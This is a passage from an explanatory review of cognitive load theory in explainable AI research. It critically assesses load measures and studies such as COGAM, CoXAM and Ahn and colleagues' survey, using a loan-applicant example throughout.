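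The theory originally described two kinds of load, intrinsic and extraneous. Researchers later added a third, germane load (Young and Sewell, 2015, *Applying cognitive load theory to medical education*). To illustrate all three, suppose the bank draws Dana's feature-importance explanation as a bar chart that starts from the average applicant's 75%, with one bar for each of the five factors.

Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. It depends on how many elements the reader has to consider together, which *What does germane load mean?* calls their interactivity. The reader needs only one bar to see that the missed payments lowered Dana's estimate by 14 points. To work out whether Dana would have got the loan without them, the reader has to consider that bar, the final estimate and the bank's threshold together. The estimate would have been 58 + 14 = 72, which is above the threshold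 of 70. Intrinsic load also depends on what the reader already knows. Lee has seen missed payments and high debts together so often that Lee sees them as a single pattern.

Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If the bank labelled the bars A to E and explained the letters in a key below, Dana would have to look back and forth while remembering which letter was which. Writing each bar's meaning beside it, such as "missed payments", would spare her that work and keep all the information.

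Germane load is the effort of learning. Dana might stop to ask why debts matter less than missed payments, or what the model would do with a friend's application. A designer wants to reduce the effort of decoding letters but not the effort of learning, so a lower total load isn't always an improvement.

The same sentence can also help one reader and burden another. *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps novices does nothing for more proficient learners, or even harms them. A note explaining what "default" means might help Dana but would only give Lee more to read.

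### Is germane load a separate thing?

Sweller no longer counts germane load as a third, additive load. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, which he co-wrote, names only two additive sources of load and quotes the criticism that germane load is "essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load". It redefines germane load as the working memory a person devotes to intrinsic load. On this view, Dana's chart imposes two loads, and germane load is the attention Dana gives to the useful, intrinsic one.

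*Beyond Cognitive Load Theory* objects to dividing cognitive load into types, partly because different mental tasks use overlapping networks in the brain. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two types of load can use the same networks and still be distinct. If a researcher changes only the labels on Dana's chart and reading becomes easier, the difference is extraneous load, whichever brain regions are involved.

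*Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) raises the possibility that people may not be able to tell intrinsic load from germane load when they rate themselves. Many questionnaires meant to measure germane load also ask about understanding instead. A scale used in *Better together?* includes the statement "This activity really enhanced my knowledge and understanding". Its five germane items agree closely, with an alpha of .95, but that doesn't show that they measure load. Ahn and Alikhani's single germane item likewise asks how each explanation enhanced the reader's understanding of the decision.

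Someone who answers "a lot" to that question is reporting perceived understanding, which is one of the outcomes explanations should improve. A study that finds people value explanations with high "germane load" may therefore have found only that people value explanations they feel they understand.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Single effort rating | Whether one version feels harder than another | Where the effort comes from |
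| NASA-TLX | Overall workload, including time pressure and frustration | How much is intrinsic, extraneous or germane |
| Klepsch items | Whether the material or its presentation seems hard | Germane load, with much reliability |
| Response time | How long people take to read or decide | Whether they were struggling, interested or distracted |
| Secondary task | How much capacity is left over during reading | Which kind of load used up the rest |
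| EEG and other body signals | Changes from moment to moment | What caused the changes |

Research on explanations mostly measures cognitive load with questionnaires, as the examples in the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) illustrate. The simplest questionnaire has one question, such as how much mental effort a person invested, answered on a scale from 1 to 9. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, point out that a single question gives no way to separate real differences from measurement error. They also cite evidence that ratings made after a task are generally higher than the average of ratings made during it. Some researchers infer extraneous load when people report high effort and then do badly, but difficult material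 would produce the same result.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. NASA researchers Hart and Staveland published it in 1988. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a large meeting on human-computer interaction, used it. In the original version, each person also weights the six aspects by comparing them in pairs. Many researchers skip this step and use what *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) calls the "raw" index.

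The raw and weighted scores can differ a lot. Suppose Lee, after a batch of applications, gives 70 out of 100 for mental demand, 60 for time pressure, 65 for effort, 30 for poor performance, 40 for frustration and 5 for physical demand. The raw score is the average, 45. If Lee's comparisons give these aspects weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, the weighted score is 885 / 15 = 59. Neither score shows whether the explanation or the queue of applicants caused the load.

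Klepsch and colleagues designed their questionnaire to measure three kinds of cognitive load separately. They first had 97 people rate 24 learning situations, each designed to be high or low in one kind of load. They tried two rating methods, one that trained people in the theory beforehand and one that used ordinary statements and required no training. Training looked promising but was impractical for large studies, so the researchers improved the statements and tested them again with 65 to 95 people per task.

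*Visualizing Quantum States* (2024) used items of this kind. For intrinsic load, people rated whether "many things needed to be kept in mind simultaneously", and for extraneous load, whether it was exhausting to find the important information. Both questions would suit a loan explanation. The germane items are weaker. When *Punchline with(out) purpose* used the scale, alpha was .81 for extraneous load, .66 for intrinsic load and only .47 for germane load. One germane item asked whether people had aimed to understand everything correctly, which is closer to motivation than to load. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) chose a newer questionnaire by Krieglstein and colleagues over NASA-TLX because it separates the three loads.

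Behavioural measures avoid the problems of self-report but have their own. A long reading time may mean that the chart is confusing or that the reader is interested. Researchers can also give people a secondary task, such as tapping a steady rhythm with their feet while they read. A less regular rhythm suggests that reading is using more of their capacity, but tapping also adds load, and it disturbs people with a smaller working memory more.

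Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Like pupil size and heart rate, it can track load throughout reading without interrupting the reader with questions. Klepsch and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell what triggered a change in such signals, and none of these measures distinguishes the three kinds of load.

### The explanation, the situation and the person

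A high score for Lee on any measure of cognitive load could result from a complicated explanation, a distraction, or a small working memory. If Lee can hold four elements in mind and a phone call about another customer takes up two of them, an explanation that links three elements would overload Lee during the call but not at a quieter time. A colleague who can hold six elements could handle the call and the explanation at once.

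Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. If the same people read several explanations under the same conditions, differences between their ratings reflect the explanations. If everyone reads the same explanation and a random half also has a deadline or a second task, the difference between the two groups' ratings reflects the situation. Capacity needs its own test, commonly digit span, in which people repeat longer and longer strings of digits.

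Only capacity is a stable difference between people. A bank could in principle measure each person's capacity once and use it to choose explanations, as it might with decision-making style. It couldn't use a load rating this way, because Lee's rating on Monday also depends on that day's explanation and queue.

### Estimating load from the chart itself

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to estimate load without asking readers. They compared two ways of showing how each factor affects a model's prediction of a house's price. A sparse linear model gives each important factor one weight, drawn as a bar. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each factor its own curve, so an extra room can add more to the price of a small house than of a large one. Curves usually describe the data more accurately but take more reading. The researchers' hybrid, called COGAM, keeps some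 curves, replaces others with bars and drops the least useful factors.

They divided each curve into "visual chunks" at its turning points, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. The load of a whole display is then

load ∝ C + αL + βB,

where C is the number of chunks in all the curves, L the number of straight-line graphs and B the number of bars. To find α and β, the researchers had 305 people study one of 27 displays for a memory test and timed them. The logarithm of reading time rose by 0.039 per chunk, 0.071 per straight-line graph and 0.048 per bar. If these are natural logarithms, each bar added about 5% to reading time. A typical curve had 3.4 chunks and added about 14%. For a loan model with Dana's five factors, five such curves would take about half as long again to study as five bars.

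The detailed results support the formula less well. In the original regression, each extra curve lengthened reading time, but extra chunks in the same number of curves shortened it. The researchers got a positive figure per chunk only by assuming a fixed number of chunks per curve, so the data support counting curves more than counting their bends. The published value of β, 0.686, also looks like a mistake. It is roughly the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph, but the formula needs the ratio of a bar to a chunk, which is 0.048 / 0.039, or about 1.2. Even with age and recall accuracy included, the regression explained only 34% of the variation in log reading time, so it can't predict a particular person's reading time well.

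Simpler displays were not always less accurate. In simulations with four datasets, the hybrid could match the accuracy of the curves on two of them, with about the same load as the bars. On a third, lowering the load also lowered accuracy. On the fourth, the bars were already slightly more accurate than the curves.

Abdul and colleagues then showed 381 people the bars, the curves or the hybrid for one of these datasets. People were slowest to read the curves and reproduced them least well from memory. But when they could see the display again and had to say how much a change in one factor would change the price, people were most accurate with the curves and least accurate with the bars. They could read the answer off the curves but had to multiply to get it from the bars.

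Self-rated load didn't differ between the displays, perhaps because all of them were hard to memorise and each person saw only one. It averaged 5.77 out of 7. The results for ease of understanding are unclear because the bars scored better than the curves in the paper's statistics, but its text describes the bars as the hardest to understand. The participants were unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who started, only 398 passed the screening test, so most lay people might struggle with all three displays.

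### When an explanation saves effort

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, measured the effort of making a whole decision rather than of studying a chart. He analysed answers from 246 medical students who judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each student saw one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, and rated the effort of each judgement from 1 to 7.

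| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the whole model works | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Example-based | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Contrastive (why not the other answer) | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Feature-importance (relevant area marked) | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

Every type of explanation reduced effort compared with none. This is consistent with the COGAM results, because reading an explanation takes effort but may save more effort elsewhere. Without an explanation, the students had no marked area to show them where to look, so they had to search an image they could barely interpret. Their accuracy was no better than guessing.

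Herm also reports a correlation of −.86 between effort and performance, but the link for individual students was probably much weaker. The p-value of .024 fits a comparison of only seven averages, one for each level of the effort scale, and such averages hide most of the differences between people. The study scored only whether each answer was right, so it can't show whether students who found the marked area easy to use would have noticed a mistake by the model.

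Later research suggests that easier explanations are not always better. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested explanations for cybersecurity analysts and found that counterfactuals led to the highest NASA-TLX scores and took extra time but improved accuracy. Cau and Spano's loan experiment showed a similar trade-off. Evidence is also mixed on whether explanations add load at all. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites both an argument that any explanation can reduce effort and a study that found no difference.

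### Does the format matter?

In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) presented the same information in three formats. Their 213 participants tried to soft-boil an egg in a virtual cooker by adjusting settings that a computer had recommended. One group saw a bar chart of which settings to change, another a list of rules and a third a short text. Explanations increased success without raising task load, and the three formats did about equally well on every measure. The computer was searching for good settings rather than making a prediction about a case, so the result may not carry over to predictions about loans.

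*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found differences in cognitive load. In the study, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease in 40 simulated cases with advice from a conversational AI. The AI's explanations came in four formats.

| Format | NASA-TLX | Time | Correct | Trust (out of 5) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 93 seconds | 97.3% | 4.05 | 5 |
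| Table | 7.34 | 88 seconds | 96.8% | 3.02 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 92 seconds | 96.4% | 4.17 | 8 |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 106 seconds | 95.5% | 3.53 | 2 |

The paper doesn't give the range of its NASA-TLX scores, so we can't tell whether any format was demanding in absolute terms. The scores for the decision tree and the flowchart differ by about one standard deviation, which is large. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but nearly every answer was right, so a better format could have improved accuracy only slightly.

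The doctors' preferences didn't follow their load ratings. Highlighted text had the second-highest load rating, yet it was the most trusted and most popular format. The doctors who chose it said it was familiar and kept the full context of the case. Four doctors had no preference. The formats ranked differently again by time, which depended on the quality of the advice. Decision trees took 79 seconds when the AI was reliable and 107 seconds when it made more mistakes, but self-rated load did not change significantly.

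The studies' designs may explain part of their disagreement about self-rated load. Herm had each person rate every format, as did Chu and colleagues, and both studies found clear differences. The studies by Abdul and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues showed each person only one format, and neither found any. People who see a single chart have nothing to compare it with, and differences between people add noise to the ratings. Comparing several formats may also make people notice differences they would ignore in everyday use, where a bank, for example, would send them only one.

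### Trading accuracy for time

Counting charts or asking for ratings doesn't show how people use an explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 24 students think aloud while using two kinds of explanation. One kind gives weights, the numbers by which the reader multiplies each factor, and the other gives rules in the form of a decision tree. The students had to guess the AI's prediction or change one factor to flip it. The researchers then built a computer model of the students' reasoning, called CoXAM.

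The researchers identified seven strategies, illustrated here with Dana's loan. Some students guessed the prediction from weights by doing rough arithmetic, like adding up Dana's points. Others skipped the numbers and reasoned that a large negative factor probably meant refusal. With rules, students followed the branches. For Dana, two missed payments and then debts over 40% of income would lead to refusal. To flip a prediction, students reversed the arithmetic, adjusted an important factor by intuition, or moved a factor across one of the tree's thresholds. Some repeated a change they had made earlier.

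CoXAM assumes that people choose the strategy with the highest value,

V = U − γT.

U is the chance of a correct answer, T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is how much accuracy a person would give up to save one second. The model allows one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation, plus a decision time that grows when the evidence is unclear. It also simulates forgetting, so people are more likely to recall a weight or threshold that they used often and recently.

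When simulated people judged wine quality with the explanation in view, following the rules took 8.7 seconds and gave 72.1% accuracy, while judging the weights intuitively took 11.2 seconds and gave 75.5%. The extra 2.5 seconds added 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, or about 1.4 points per second. Anyone who values a second more than that is better off using the rules. When both kinds of explanation were available across trials, the model favoured the rules.

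As γ rises, the model's simulated people consider fewer factors and become less accurate. They also resort to repeating old answers when the task is hard. The model estimates that people given rules did this in about 43% of attempts to flip a prediction, although it worked only 21% to 33% of the time.

Rawshan and colleagues compared the model with 340 people who judged wines and mushrooms. Rules were harder to use from memory. For mushrooms, people with rules matched the AI's prediction 78.7% of the time when they could see the rules and 63.9% when they couldn't. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. With the explanation in view, rules were better than weights for matching the AI's predictions about mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), but weights were better for flipping its predictions about wine (43.6% against 26.8%).

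Shortening the explanation from six weights to three, or from a three-level tree to a two-level one, had no significant effect on accuracy. Designers who cut factors to reduce load may gain less than they expect, at least when the longer version has only six factors.

CoXAM's accuracy across conditions correlated at .91 with people's accuracy when they guessed predictions, and at .72 when they tried to flip them. The researchers fitted the model to the same people's answers, so this is an easier test than predicting how new people will behave. CoXAM also represents effort only as time and does not predict how demanding an explanation feels. It gives each person a single γ, which could be high because the person faced a deadline or because they always prefer a quick answer. Distinguishing these causes would require testing the same people with and without time pressure.

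## What did a survey that measured both load and style find?

Someone who wants only a brief explanation may be pressed for time or may make every decision quickly. A study must measure both load and style to tell which. Ahn, Alikhani, Yu-Ru Lin and Eunjeong Cheon measured both in an online survey in which each participant compared six explanations of one decision. They concluded that an explanation's value depends on who reads it, and recommended fitting explanations to people's "cognitive traits". The survey is good evidence about which explanations lay people like, but much weaker evidence that decision-making style affects those preferences.

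The survey dates from 2022 and the paper from February 2025. The paper appears only as a preprint in rankdblp's *Yongsu Ahn*, a list of Ahn's publications that runs into 2026.

### Six explanations of the same decision

Ahn and colleagues recruited 839 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One of the three recruitment rounds targeted people aged 55 or over. Participants first described themselves and rated one statement for each of the five styles in the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of six decisions to imagine receiving. In these scenarios, a bank refused them a loan, a diagnostic tool found nothing wrong or warned of a heart condition, a driving app predicted a 20-minute delay on the way to a meeting, or a streaming service recommended films they liked or films they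 didn't.

Every participant read six explanations of that decision in random order. In the loan scenario, the applicant was unemployed.

| Explanation | What the applicant read, in short |
|---|---|
| Complete | You have no late payments, a good credit score of 750, $10,000 of credit and $20,000 in your account, but you are unemployed with no income. You are a single woman and pay rent. |
| Counterfactual | With a job paying more than $40,000, you could have got the loan. |
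| Other applicant | You have no job or income. A customer who got the loan had a job and earned $32,500 more. |
| Past self | Two years ago you got a loan because you had a job paying more than $40,000. Now you have no job or income. |
| Short example | The most similar customer who was refused had a credit score 150 points lower and $1,000 more credit, and was single. |
| Detailed example | The most similar customer who was refused had no late payments, a credit score of 600, similar credit and savings, and no job or income. Like you, she was single and in her forties. |

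These texts differ in several ways at once. The complete version contains the most facts about the applicant and is the only one without a comparison, so its ranking can't show whether people were reacting to the number of facts or to the missing comparison. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) avoided this problem by varying the format of explanations separately from their complexity. The short example never mentions unemployment, the obvious reason for the refusal, so people could rank it last because it explains nothing, even if they have no objection to examples.

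Participants ranked the six texts on five criteria: sufficient detail and completeness, help in understanding the decision, usefulness for deciding what to do, trust, and overall preference. They also answered one question about each of three types of cognitive load: how difficult the information was overall (intrinsic), how hard it was to tell important from unimportant information in each explanation (extraneous), and how each explanation had improved their understanding of the decision (germane).

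Ahn and colleagues discarded 141 responses and analysed the other 698. One of their rules removed anyone who gave the same ranking on all five qualities. Some of those people were probably careless, but others may have thought the clearest explanation was also the most useful and trustworthy. People who go by first impressions seem especially likely to answer that way, so the rule may have removed some of the intuitive participants the study needed.

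### Motivation, opportunity and ability

Ahn and colleagues used the motivation-opportunity-ability (MOA) model to connect people's styles with their preferences. The model comes partly from consumer research, where MacInnis, Moorman and Jaworski applied it in 1991 to how people process brand information in advertisements. According to the model, people are more likely to make an effort if they want to, circumstances allow it and they feel capable. Dana might study the bank's reasons closely because she needs the money, has a free evening and knows how credit scores work. If she had to reply to another lender within ten minutes, her motivation and knowledge would help her much less.

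The survey measured motivation, opportunity and ability with one statement each. Participants rated whether they felt it was necessary to think about and investigate the reasons for the decision (motivation), whether they had enough time to do so (opportunity), and whether they had the knowledge to understand the information about those reasons (ability). Ahn and colleagues call the three together "cognitive engagement". In their framework, personal traits and the scenario affect engagement, the explanations cause load, and all of these affect the value people find in an explanation.

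Opportunity is similar to the load created by a reader's circumstances, since both depend on available time, but nobody in the survey had a real deadline. Participants also rated their engagement before they saw any explanation, so the ability question measured how well they expected to cope.

The scenarios changed engagement in plausible ways. People who imagined the refused loan or the heart warning were more motivated than those who imagined film recommendations. People in the two medical scenarios felt less able to understand the information, and those who imagined the driving app felt they had less time. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so these differences are good evidence that the situation affects how people approach an explanation.

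### Complete explanations ranked highest, but not for the loan

Across all six scenarios, participants ranked the complete explanation highest on all five qualities and the short example lowest. The counterfactual came second to last on detail and on helping people understand the decision. The detailed example came second to last on trust and usefulness.

The ranking of the explanations changed with the scenario. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the comparison with another applicant were the most popular, and the complete explanation did worse than in the other scenarios. For the driving app, the comparison with the past self did about as well as the complete explanation. This comparison told people that heavy snow had fallen the night before and that they usually arrived on time when there was no snow. For the heart warning, the comparison with another patient did as well as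 the complete explanation.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals and comparisons with others suit decisions that someone either wins or loses. But people may have preferred the counterfactual in the loan scenario simply because the applicant had a good record and no income, so one sentence about employment covered nearly everything that mattered. Dana was refused because of missed payments, debts and a short time in her job, and a counterfactual about the payments would leave out the other two reasons. The survey had only one loan scenario, so it can't show whether people would still prefer the counterfactual in a case like Dana's.

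The complete loan explanation also mentioned that the applicant was a single woman, although American law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. Five people in this scenario complained about the use of demographic details. Those details and the explanation's length may both have reduced support for it.

The paper's discussion section partly contradicts these rankings, which are the better guide. It describes contrastive explanations as less effective in time-sensitive situations and for decisions with winners and losers. But in the results, the comparison with the past self did especially well in the time-sensitive driving scenario, and the comparison with another applicant was among the favourites for the loan.

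Participants gave some reasons for their choices in written comments. About three-quarters mentioned a general property of the explanations, most often that they were easy (126 mentions) or clear (66), and less often that they were detailed (34). Similarly, the 87 people in *“Good” XAI Design* valued comprehensibility above other properties of explanations. Another 135 participants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues referred to particular facts. In the loan scenario, 17 mentioned employment and 17 mentioned income, often confident that these were what mattered. Some people may therefore prefer an explanation because it confirms what they already believed about loans.

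Other comments show real disagreement about comparisons. Thirteen participants disliked all comparisons, and as a group they ranked the complete explanation first. Seventeen liked being compared with similar people, and as a group they ranked the two examples first and second, although the whole sample ranked the short example last. Both groups are small. Ahn and colleagues formed them from people's accounts of their rankings, so it is unsurprising that the comments match the rankings. The researchers didn't report whether the groups differed in decision-making style.

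### Easy to sort through, but less informative

In the clearest result about load, the complete explanation scored higher than the other five on enhancing people's understanding of the decision, but worse than four of them on how easily people could pick out the important information (p < .001 for all of these differences). The counterfactual made the important information easiest to pick out, but ranked near the bottom for understanding.

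This comparison is fairly secure because each participant judged all six texts, so differences between people can't explain it, but it does depend on what the questions measured. A counterfactual with one condition contains almost nothing unimportant, so it will score well on the extraneous question however well it is written. The result shows that people can feel they learn more from a text that takes more sorting, but it doesn't show that poor presentation caused the extra work. A complete explanation that put the decisive facts first might have scored well on both questions.

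It is also unclear how much participants learned, because, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, the survey measured only perceived understanding. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's ratings in a real decision task did not predict how well they performed in it. In the loan example, the counterfactual gives the income the applicant would need, while the complete explanation lists her circumstances but not that figure. A test question about whether a job paying $45,000 would have been enough might therefore have favoured the counterfactual. A test at the end of the survey wouldn't have shown which explanation helped, because every participant had read all six and could have learned the answer from any of them.

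*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as information and defines its value as the improvement it makes possible in a particular decision. These rankings would not measure value under that definition. The refused applicant, for example, might be deciding whether to reapply now or look for work first, and an explanation she ranks fifth could still help her most with that choice.

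### How much of the preference passes through style?

Ahn and colleagues fitted a path model for each of the six explanations to study how all these variables are related. A path model is a set of regressions in which the outcome of one can be a predictor in another. The final outcomes in each model were whether a participant ranked the model's explanation first or second on each of the five qualities. This coding loses some information, since it treats third place the same as sixth.

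The coefficients are standardised, so each gives the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. People with a more rational style reported more motivation (0.07), opportunity (0.12) and ability (0.07), and people with a more avoidant style reported less ability (−0.11). These links are weak. Even the strongest, between rational style and opportunity, corresponds to only about 1.4% of the variation in opportunity. Men also described themselves as more rational than women did, and that link (0.19) was stronger than any of these.

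With 698 people, the standard error of such a coefficient is about 0.04, so 0.07 is at the edge of statistical significance. Testing five styles against three kinds of engagement takes 15 tests, and after correcting for that many, only the rational style's link with opportunity would clearly remain significant. The same links appear in several of the six models, but this doesn't make them more reliable, because each person's style and engagement scores are the same whichever explanation the model is about.

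Part of the pattern could also come from some participants' tendency to agree with statements, which would raise their scores on the rational style and on all three engagement questions. That tendency can't explain the negative link between the avoidant style and ability, but it could easily produce positive links of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

To reach an explanation's value, the influence of style has to pass through a second link, and the two coefficients multiply. In the model for the comparison with the past self, people who felt they had more time valued the explanation slightly less, with coefficients from −0.06 to −0.09. The largest indirect effect of the rational style by this route is therefore

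0.12 × (−0.09) ≈ −0.011.

With six explanations, each one is in the top two for about a third of participants on average. If that share applies to this explanation, a rise of one standard deviation in rational style would lower it by roughly half a percentage point. A study would need about 65,000 people to detect a simple correlation this small with 80% power.

Measurement error probably made the effect look somewhat smaller than it is. The survey measured style and opportunity with one question each. If both questions had a reliability of .55, the observed correlation of 0.12 between them would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.22. The indirect effect would still be only about one percentage point, unless the ranking was also very unreliable.

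Style might instead affect value through load. For example, intuitive people might dislike a long explanation because they find it more tiring. Ahn and colleagues found no significant link between personal characteristics and either extraneous or germane load, which doesn't support this idea but doesn't rule it out. With single questions of the same reliability, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.11, roughly the smallest correlation that a survey of 698 people can reliably detect.

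Ahn and colleagues describe the scores as relative ratings converted from rankings, although their appendix lists five-point scales for every variable. If participants did rank the explanations, someone who found all six exhausting could have the same scores as someone who found all six effortless. The survey could then show whether intuitive people find long explanations harder than short ones, but not whether they find explanations harder than other people do.

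### Does style change which explanation people prefer?

An indirect path from style to value doesn't show that style moderates the advantage of one explanation over another. Each of the six path models covers only one type of explanation, so none has a variable for explanation type, a product term for style and type, or a coefficient that directly measures moderation.

Rankings partly solve this problem. If rational people rank the complete explanation higher, they must rank another explanation lower. A direct path from style to the rank of one explanation would therefore be a sign of moderation, especially if the path differed clearly between models. Ahn and colleagues report a similar path for education, with more educated people more likely to find the complete explanation understandable. They describe no such path for any decision-making style, and they don't test whether the coefficients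 differ between explanations.

So the survey contains better evidence for fitting explanations to people's education than to their decision-making style. A claim about style would need evidence that the effect of an explanation varies with style. *The Effect of Type of Explanation on Algorithm Appreciation* (2026) reports this kind of result for a different trait. People assessed predictions of a hypothetical relative's risk of diabetes, and the effect of the type of explanation varied with their willingness to take risks.

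Some of the smaller effects may also be due to chance, because the study ran so many tests. If each model linked the five values to five styles, three kinds of engagement, three kinds of load, five scenario comparisons and three demographic traits, it had 19 × 5 = 95 paths, and the six models had 570 in all. If none of these effects were real, about 28 would still be significant at the 5% level. Ahn and colleagues corrected for multiple testing when they compared pairs of explanations, but they report no correction for the path models.

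### The strongest predictor almost repeats the outcome

Germane load was the strongest predictor of value in the path models. It predicted all five qualities for every explanation, with coefficients from about 0.16 to 0.48. Effects of that size in a sample this large are not plausibly due to chance.

Much of this probably comes from the wording of the germane question. It asks about understanding rather than effort, so it nearly repeats one of the five outcomes. The links with trust, usefulness and preference are more informative, but they show only that people like and trust explanations they feel they understand.

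The direction of influence is uncertain too. The models assume that germane load affects value, but participants judged both in the same sitting. Someone who liked an explanation for its friendly wording might then have said that it also helped them understand. A model in which value affects germane load could fit the data equally well.

The survey gives designers no reason to try to raise people's germane load by making them work harder at explanations. Participants reported how much an explanation had helped them, and they could have felt helped with very little effort.

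### Some coefficients have two opposite readings

Intrinsic load is one of two variables in the paper that are hard to interpret because the text and the numbers disagree. Ahn and colleagues state that higher scores mean more manageable information, and they take average scores above 3.5 out of 5 as a sign that people coped well in every scenario. But when they discuss the path models, they treat higher scores as higher load.

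The other is ability, where they read negative coefficients in opposite ways for two explanations.

| Path | Coefficient | Reading by Ahn and colleagues | What the sign and stated coding imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-clear diagnosis → intrinsic score | 0.18 | The information was harder | The information was more manageable |
| Intrinsic score → preference for the counterfactual | 0.06 | People prefer it when load is high | People prefer it when the information is manageable |
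| Ability → finding the counterfactual understandable | −0.09 | People who feel more able value it more | People who feel less able value it more |
| Ability → finding the short example useful | −0.10 | People who feel less able value it more | The same |

Both readings of the intrinsic load scores give somewhat odd results. If high scores mean the information was manageable, people found a medical diagnosis easier than the scenario it was compared with, apparently a welcome film recommendation. If they mean the information was difficult, people found even the film recommendations hard. Ahn and colleagues may have reversed the scores for the path models without saying so, which would make both parts of their text correct.

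One reading implies that a bank should offer counterfactuals to people who struggle with the information, and the other implies that it should offer them to people who find it easy. The effects are small in either case. The path from the all-clear diagnosis through intrinsic load to a preference for the counterfactual is 0.18 × 0.06, or about 0.011. Until someone checks the original data, the survey can't support a rule about which explanation suits people under high intrinsic load.

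For ability, the error is most likely in the text, because both coefficients for the counterfactual have a minus sign. If so, people who felt less able found the counterfactual more understandable, just as they found the short example more useful. That would fit the idea that brief explanations help people who lack confidence, but Ahn and colleagues write the reverse.

### How the same data could test moderation

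The survey already contains what a direct test needs, since every participant has style scores and a ranking of all six explanations. A simple version would turn each ranking into points, from 6 for first place to 1 for last. For each person, it would then subtract the average for the four short explanations from the average for the two thorough ones:

D = (complete + detailed example) / 2 − (sum of the four short explanations) / 4.

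A person with a high D prefers thorough explanations. If D rises with the rational score, style moderates the effect of thoroughness on preference. A single test of this relationship with 698 people would have 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.11. With a reliability of .55 for the style question, that observed correlation corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.14 between rational style and D.

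An average like D could hide differences between particular explanations, especially as the short example was so poor. A rank-ordered logit model would use the whole ranking. It gives each explanation j an appeal for each person i:

U = a + bR + cI.

R and I are the person's rational and intuitive scores. The values of a, b and c differ between explanations, and a also differs between scenarios. The chance that a person ranks explanation j first is exp(U) for that explanation divided by the sum of exp(U) for all six. The model then removes the first choice and applies the same formula to the remaining five, and so on down the ranking.

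If rational people liked all six explanations more by the same amount, the predicted rankings wouldn't change, so style can matter in this model only by changing the differences in appeal between explanations. The complete explanation is the reference, so its b is set to zero, and the test is whether the other five b values are also zero. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* used a related method, choice-based conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature of an explanation contributes to people's choices.

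Suppose, as an invented example, that the counterfactual's appeal is 0.5 below the complete explanation's for someone with an average rational score, and that each additional standard deviation of rational style lowers it by 0.3. Someone one standard deviation below the average would prefer the counterfactual 45% of the time, and someone one standard deviation above it would do so 31% of the time. Style clearly moderates preference here, but both people would usually prefer the complete explanation, so a bank that could send each person only one explanation should send both of them the complete one. If the two explanations were equally appealing to someone with an average score, the figures would be 57% and 43%, and the best choice would depend on style.

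The analysis should leave out the germane load scores, because they nearly repeat the outcome and participants gave them after reading the explanations. Opportunity is the survey's safest measure for studying limited time, since participants rated it before reading the explanations. It could enter the model the same way as the style scores. The researchers should also repeat the analysis including the people they removed for giving identical rankings, in case that rule excluded mainly intuitive participants.

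The same data can't show whether decision-making style matters for loans in particular. Only about 116 people saw the loan scenario, too few to reliably detect correlations below about 0.26. A new study of refused loans would need a larger sample, a full style questionnaire and a short example that mentions the applicant's unemployment.

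## Do rational and intuitive people value different explanations?

Ahn and colleagues expected rational people to seek out explanations more than intuitive people do. Another possibility is that both groups want explanations, but of different types. Riefle and colleagues (2022) predicted that examples would suit intuitive readers, while rules and feature-importance explanations would suit rational ones. If this matching hypothesis is right, a bank could give applicants a short questionnaire about how they make decisions and choose the type of explanation based on their answers.

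### Examples for some, rules for others

The prediction is plausible because the types of explanation call for different kinds of judgement. Dana can look at five similar borrowers and get a feeling for whether the comparison is fair. With a rule, Dana has to check conditions and draw a conclusion, which is closer to how rational people say they decide.

But examples can also take a lot of analysis. To tell whether the five borrowers really are similar, Dana has to compare their incomes, debts and payment records, while the rule has only two conditions to check. If intuitive readers are simply people who especially dislike effort, they should want whichever explanation is quickest to use. In the wine task that Rawshan and colleagues simulated, rules were quicker to use than weights, so on this account rules could suit them best.

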